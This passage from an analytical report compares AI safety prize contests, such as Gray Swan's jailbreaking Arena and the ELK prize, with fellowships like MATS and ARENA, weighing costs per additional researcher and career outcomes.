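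Universities present the challenge mainly as training. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* calls it a training ground for AI and cybersecurity researchers and practitioners. In Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*, a Purdue professor values students' chance to use the same tools as leading AI companies. These are good reasons to enter, but they apply to students who already work in a relevant laboratory. There are so few teams that Amazon could easily ask every participant a year later where they work. The teams it rejected would be a reasonable comparison group, because their professors also wrote proposals.

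### Testing contracts and research jobs

A paid tester looks for failures in a system that a client has chosen. A safety researcher has to choose a question, explain why failures happen or how to prevent them, and usually publish the answer. Researchers also test models, but a high score on the Arena is much better evidence of ability to test than of ability to do research. Testing contracts count as paid work in AI safety, so they can make someone an insider without bringing them closer to a research post.

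Gray Swan is the only one of these organisers that seems to have reported hiring its entrants. Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* reports that the company offered winners of the 2024 contest priority for jobs and internships. By June 2025 it had hired more than ten contractors directly from the Arena, made several full-time hires and taken interns into its research teams. The interns are the clearest sign of a route into research. Gray Swan has also claimed to have connected "dozens" of participants with contracts and jobs. If that means between 24 and 60 people, it is 0.4% to 0.9% of the 6,600 members, close to the share of Apart's participants known to have found placements. However, most of these may be contracts, which can last a few days.

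The ten best performers in the spring 2025 contest won fast-tracked job interviews with UK AISI and Gray Swan. UK AISI employs researchers, so its interviews could have led to research jobs, but neither organisation seems to have said whether anyone took up the offer or got a job.

Two competitors' careers show how a contest can lead to more work. Ayla Croft competed in Gray Swan's first contest from Puerto Rico, an idea Croft would have laughed at a year earlier (Croft, *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*). Croft later wrote a technical guide for Gray Swan's blog, which suggests a continuing relationship but not necessarily a job. HackAPrompt, a rival contest site, describes a competitor called Valen who won more than $5,000 in its first contest and more than $23,000 in one held by Anthropic, and who now tests models full-time for leading AI companies. Valen may not be typical,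 since HackAPrompt claims more than 30,000 competitors and would naturally feature one of the most successful.

The 2026 contests were mostly similar to earlier ones. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored Gray Swan's October contest, and the security company CrowdStrike held one with $100,000 in prizes in September. None of the laboratories seems to have said that it recruited staff from these events. Gray Swan told entrants that it would invite the best of them to test real systems for its clients, and on *Proving Ground*, the page for its weekly challenges, it promises a track record that leads to well-paid security work. Some of the client testing takes place on private arenas under non-disclosure agreements, so participants can gain experience but can't show the results to a research employer.

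Demand for testers has grown. In 2023 CyberScoop reported that no industry existed to test AI models at scale. By 2026 Gray Swan had 20 large business customers and a valuation of $200 million, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a longer Bosnian version of the Forbes article.

But Gray Swan also uses the Arena's data to train Shade, an AI agent that automatically looks for weaknesses in models. In December 2025 the company announced a study with Stanford which found that specialised AI agents could outperform most human professionals at testing the security of computer systems, at a fraction of the cost. Testing computer systems is a different task from red-teaming a language model, and Fredrikson still wants more human testers. Even so, competitors' attempts are helping to automate the easier part of the work, so someone who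 does well on the Arena and hopes for a long career should probably use testing contracts to pay for learning research skills.

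## Prize money compared with fellowships and training programmes, 2025–2026

A good red-teamer who wants to do research still needs someone to teach them how. A funder can pay for that teaching directly, through a fellowship or a training course, or can offer a prize and hope that it attracts able people. The two approaches are hard to compare because contest organisers usually report how much they paid and how many people entered, but seldom what entrants did afterwards, while fellowship organisers report what their alumni went on to do, but seldom how much they spent on each one.

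### Prize money per submission

For a contest, the easiest figure to work out is the prize money divided by the number of submissions.

| Contest | Prize money | Submissions | Prize money per submission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | $15,000 | over 40 | about $375 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | $15,000 | 37 | $405 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | $10,000 | 12 | $833 |
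| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | $20,000 | 10 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize | $274,000 | 197 | $1,391 |
| AI Alignment Awards | about $66,000 | 118 | $559 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | 135 | $1,667 |

Prize money per entry rose for the AI Alignment Prize as interest in the prize declined, and a hundred worthless entries would have lowered it. A low figure mainly shows that a contest was popular or easy to enter.

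The figure also leaves out most of the entrants' work. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on his ELK proposals. If the average proposal took 20 hours, the 197 proposals took 3,940 hours, worth about $118,000 at $30 an hour. ARC's prizes paid for some of that time, but entrants who won nothing were unpaid.

Judging has a cost even when the judges are unpaid. In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's last announcement, one participant still thought the prize was a good way to spend money, and thought it mainly took up time. Another asked whether that meant the judges' time, the organisers' or the entrants'. If a judge's time is worth $100 an hour and each entry takes three hours to read and answer, judging adds $300 per entry, which nearly doubles the cost of the first round.

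Even a complete cost per submission would not be a cost per recruit:

cost per additional researcher = cost per submission ÷ share of submissions that lead to an additional researcher

A contest that costs $375 per submission and recruits one entrant in 400 spends $150,000 per recruit, while one that costs $2,000 per submission and recruits one in 20 spends $40,000. The share of entrants recruited matters far more than the prize money, and no contest organiser has measured it.

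### What MATS alumni do next

Sam Marks joined MATS after winning his ELK prize. MATS is the largest mentored AI safety fellowship, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort. It reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

Apart, by comparison, knew of placements for about 0.7% of its participants. But Apart's figure covers everyone who took part, while MATS's covers only the people it selected. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort. If 80% of those 120 end up in the field, they will be a little over 4% of the applicants. That is about six times Apart's share, whereas the headline figures differ by a factor of more than 100. Some of the rejected applicants will also find AI safety jobs.

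MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It published no response rate, but it counted 446 fellows around the end of that year, so roughly 28% replied, or slightly more if some of the 446 joined after the survey. Even if 80% of the respondents worked in AI safety, they would make up only 22% of all fellows, so the survey can't be the whole basis for the claim about alumni. MATS warns in its summary of the results that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and advises treating the answers as an upper limit on the programme's impact.

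That summary is also inconsistent. Its text puts the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more in each cohort, but its breakdown by cohort, which covers 106 people, works out at 95%. The same breakdown puts 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. The 95% and 81% figures can both be true only if most respondents work for companies that count as both safety organisations and frontier labs, which seems unlikely. The figures for publications (64% had at least one after MATS) and funding (46% had received some) are more believable, though they come from the same self-selected group.

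Respondents also told MATS how the programme had helped them.

| What alumni credited | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the summary's text, connections and the CV mattered most and alumni named skills less often, but skills come first in the count. The text and the count are consistent only if the CV, connections and the reference are treated as one kind of benefit, with 75 mentions in total. A contest can add a line to a CV for far less than a fellowship costs, but it is much worse at providing a reference, and entrants who work alone make few connections.

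The survey gives little evidence of how many of these people MATS brought into the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in a testimonial that the organisation almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, but MATS chose which testimonials to print. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme, says its main goal is to speed people into AI safety careers, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Those applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. In an earlier survey he has cited, 78% of respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines very different degrees of confidence, and the survey concerned papers rather than careers.

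### ARENA and the people it trains

Training courses teach skills and don't require original research. ARENA, which teaches machine learning for safety work, brought 29 people to a shared office in London for four or five weeks in January and February 2026. ARENA received about 370 applications for 30 places.

All 29 participants answered ARENA's surveys before the first day and on the last day. On the last day, four were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, and one said this was a direct result of the course. Almost everyone else was applying for such jobs or planned to. ARENA did not report how many were hired, as the last-day survey was too early to measure this.

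Most of the 29 participants were probably already convinced that AI safety was the right field for them. They rated their confidence in this at 8.3 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 afterwards. ARENA advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety, says it is not a true entry-level programme, and had three working AI safety researchers in the group. The course helped participants learn faster, as they estimated that the material covered in four weeks of teaching would have taken them 9.4 weeks to learn alone.

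That estimate assumes they would have finished. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a part-time Saturday course, put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average. Nine of the 19 who answered put it at 30% or lower. These guesses come from people who had just enjoyed a course, so they are probably a little pessimistic about studying alone. They still point to a weakness of contests, which set a deadline but leave entrants to learn the subject on their own.

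### What an additional researcher costs

In the discussion under the AI Alignment Prize's last results, one participant asked whether any other use of the money was clearly better. Someone answered that AI safety camps had been significantly more effective, but gave no figures. In a later assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin estimated that it cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. They compared this with about $53,000 for a year of independent study, which they estimated from a funder's grant records. The camp's figure depends on their judgement of who would not have joined otherwise.

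A reader commenting on Holton and Yagudin's assessment pointed to a cost model of other training programmes. One of the assessment's authors replied with a comparison using the $30,000 figure and assuming that each new researcher does ten years of good work, which gives 333 researcher-years for $1 million. The author noted that the result depends a good deal on how soon powerful AI arrives. If AI systems take over much of the research within five years, the same money buys half as many researcher-years.

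MATS does not publish a cost per additional researcher, but its terms allow a rough estimate. In the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month and gives them $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Over ten weeks, the stipend and computing come to about $30,000 if a fellow spends the whole computing budget. The cost per additional researcher depends on how many fellows would not have entered the field without MATS. The last column shows how many additional researchers the ELK prize, at $274,000, would have had to produce to match MATS's cost per additional researcher.

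| Share of fellows who are additional | Cost of each at MATS | Additional researchers ELK would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $37,500 | 8 |
| 50% | $60,000 | 5 |
| 25% | $120,000 | 3 |
| 10% | $300,000 | 1 |

The first row credits MATS with every fellow now in the field, which can't be right for a programme that accepts about one applicant in twenty. The true share is probably in the lower rows. ELK's two known possible recruits are Marks, who may have been leaving mathematics anyway, and the friend who came to Berkeley for the contest and stayed. If both count, ELK did better than MATS would with an additional share of 10%, and a little worse than MATS would with 25%. Nobody has traced the other hundred or more people who engaged with the problem, so ELK could be ahead.

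The MATS cost excludes housing, meals, travel and staff, and the ELK cost excludes the judges' time. The recruits are also at different stages, since someone leaving MATS has spent ten weeks on research with a mentor, while a contest winner may have spent a week working alone. ARC paid Marks $20,000, and then MATS trained him. Each could list him as a success, and a funder who supported both would count him twice.

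MATS could narrow the range with little effort. In summer 2026 it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, close behind the 120 who received offers. Looking up both groups in two years could detect a gap of about 20 percentage points, but not one of five. No essay prize has enough winners and near-winners for this comparison. Choosing fellows by lot would be more rigorous, but Kidd has resisted it, arguing that every cohort matters when powerful AI may be only years away, and that mentors volunteer their time and want the best people. The second reason is stronger, because mentors who dislike the allocation can leave, but MATS could still follow up the waiting list without choosing fellows by lot.

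### The shortage of mentors

At the end of 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field needs. They said it has many able juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Because organisations can't train newcomers, they look for people who need little supervision and can contribute at once. The interviewees trusted having worked with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they already knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

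MATS benefits from this finding because its mentors write that kind of recommendation. Its report gives overall impressions of the interviews without counting how many interviewees gave each answer. But ARC had no fellowship to promote when it began relying on long visits for hiring.

If the interviewees are right, a funder who attracts more beginners may not get more researchers. Kidd makes a similar point in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026. He says some safety teams are doubling or tripling in size each year and managers have money and vacancies, yet many people who retrain to a moderate level cannot get hired. A prize that attracts many curious engineers does not solve this problem, while a fellowship at least gives a few of them a mentor.

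Contests can also take up mentors' time, because the people who can judge an alignment proposal are mostly the people who could supervise its author. Judging ELK's 197 proposals at one hour each would take 197 hours, about enough to mentor five people for ten weeks at the roughly four hours a week Kosoy once offered new researchers. Scored contests avoid this because software does most of the judging, but their entrants get the least teaching.

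The interviewees also complained that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to separate people who can work independently from people who do well only under close supervision. Contests have an advantage here that their supporters rarely mention, because entrants have no supervisor. Someone who found a new ELK strategy alone, from a long and dense report, had shown some independence. A contest entry is weaker evidence of independence now that entrants can get a good deal of help from AI systems.

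Some interviewees wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would produce little research but let them look at four or five times as many candidates. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard form that rates research taste, speed, communication and independence separately. They may learn less from such a form than they hope, because when MATS analysed its mentors' ratings from earlier cohorts, the separate scores mostly rose and fell together, and one overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation.

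### People who can't spend ten weeks in Berkeley or London

MATS runs mainly in Berkeley, with some groups in London, and accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases. Its stipend makes the programme possible for people without savings, but an engineer with a mortgage and a good job still has to leave the job or persuade an employer to grant ten weeks' leave. Of the 34 people ARENA selected from its 2026 applications, nine could not attend because of personal circumstances, although they had passed a coding test and an interview. Others in the same position presumably never applied.

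People who cannot leave home for a fellowship can still enter an essay prize or an online hackathon. So can people who would not get past an application form, since the judges see only the work. Six of the 135 submissions to the Worldviews Contest won, or 4%, which is close to the acceptance rate at MATS. The first stage of a MATS application takes one or two hours, and only applicants who advance take longer tests, whereas every contest entrant must finish the work before hearing any result. Given these odds, someone with a full-time job risks less time by applying for a fellowship, but only the contest offers a reward they could accept without leaving home.

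Contest entrants who work remotely miss the benefits of working alongside other people, which prize money can't replace. ARENA's participants rated being in the London office 9.9 out of 10, and 12 of the 29 named personal connections as one of the most valuable things they gained. One doubted they would have succeeded remotely. Part-time courses such as TARA are a reasonable compromise, because they give people with jobs a weekly class and peers. TARA's participants studied for about three and a half hours a week outside the Saturday sessions, which a working person can manage.

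### Whether selectors and funders value contests

A contest would be worth more to a newcomer if a good result helped them into a fellowship. Whether it does is unclear, because MATS has not measured contest results separately. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, analysts counted the kinds of earlier AI safety involvement each summer 2026 applicant listed and checked whether the count predicted which applicants mentors would rank. The count scored 0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. It does not distinguish someone who lists three weekend events from someone who has done three serious projects. The analysts suggest instead asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed, and a good contest entry would be a strong answer to that question.

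Other results from the same analysis also favour people with work to show. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts, and references from AI safety organisations counted for more than other references. A timed coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. All the application information together explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Application forms are evidently a weak basis for selection, which is the best argument for judging applicants' work. But nobody has compared contest scores with mentors' later ratings, so there is no proof that contests would choose better.

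Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a MATS mentor, already uses something like a private contest to assess applicants. They spend about ten hours investigating a question about the inside of a model and then present what they found. Kidd calls this kind of test MATS's favourite because it is close to the real job. He advises applicants to have some good research, something they can show and a strong reference, and he recommends independent projects and smaller programmes as ways to get them. A contest entry can provide the first two, but it can lead to a strong reference only if a judge or mentor gets to know the entrant, as happens in the later stages at Apart.

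Large funders have said little publicly about prizes since 2025, so their spending is a better guide to their preferences. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a programme whose partners had raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications. The grants were for work not yet done. The announcement does not discuss prizes, so it doesn't show whether UK AISI considered and rejected them.

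The list of grants weakens one of the main arguments for contests, that only an open call will bring in outsiders. The projects range over mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply their field's theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Like the outsiders who solved InnoCentive's problems, they are experts from a neighbouring discipline, but few professors with their reputations would write a speculative entry for a one in twenty chance of $25,000. The grants do little for people without an institution, such as a software engineer with a good idea, who would find it hard to compete with these professors on team capability, one of UK AISI's criteria.

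MATS interviewed funders, among others, and its concrete recommendations concern longer observation of candidates, better references, experience with large codebases and placements in government, but none involves a prize. Prizes remain popular with sponsors who have other aims, such as the AI companies that pay for Gray Swan's attacks on their models.

In 2019 a commenter on the AI Alignment Prize's last results suggested that prizes might not work until they paid enough, and regularly enough, for a productive researcher to live on. At MATS's rate of $5,000 a month, supporting a researcher for a year costs $60,000, which is the total the AI Alignment Prize paid to fourteen people over four rounds. The highest earner on Gray Swan's Arena made less than a fifth of that in about a year. No one has tested the commenter's theory, and a funder with $60,000 can support one researcher for a year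 directly.
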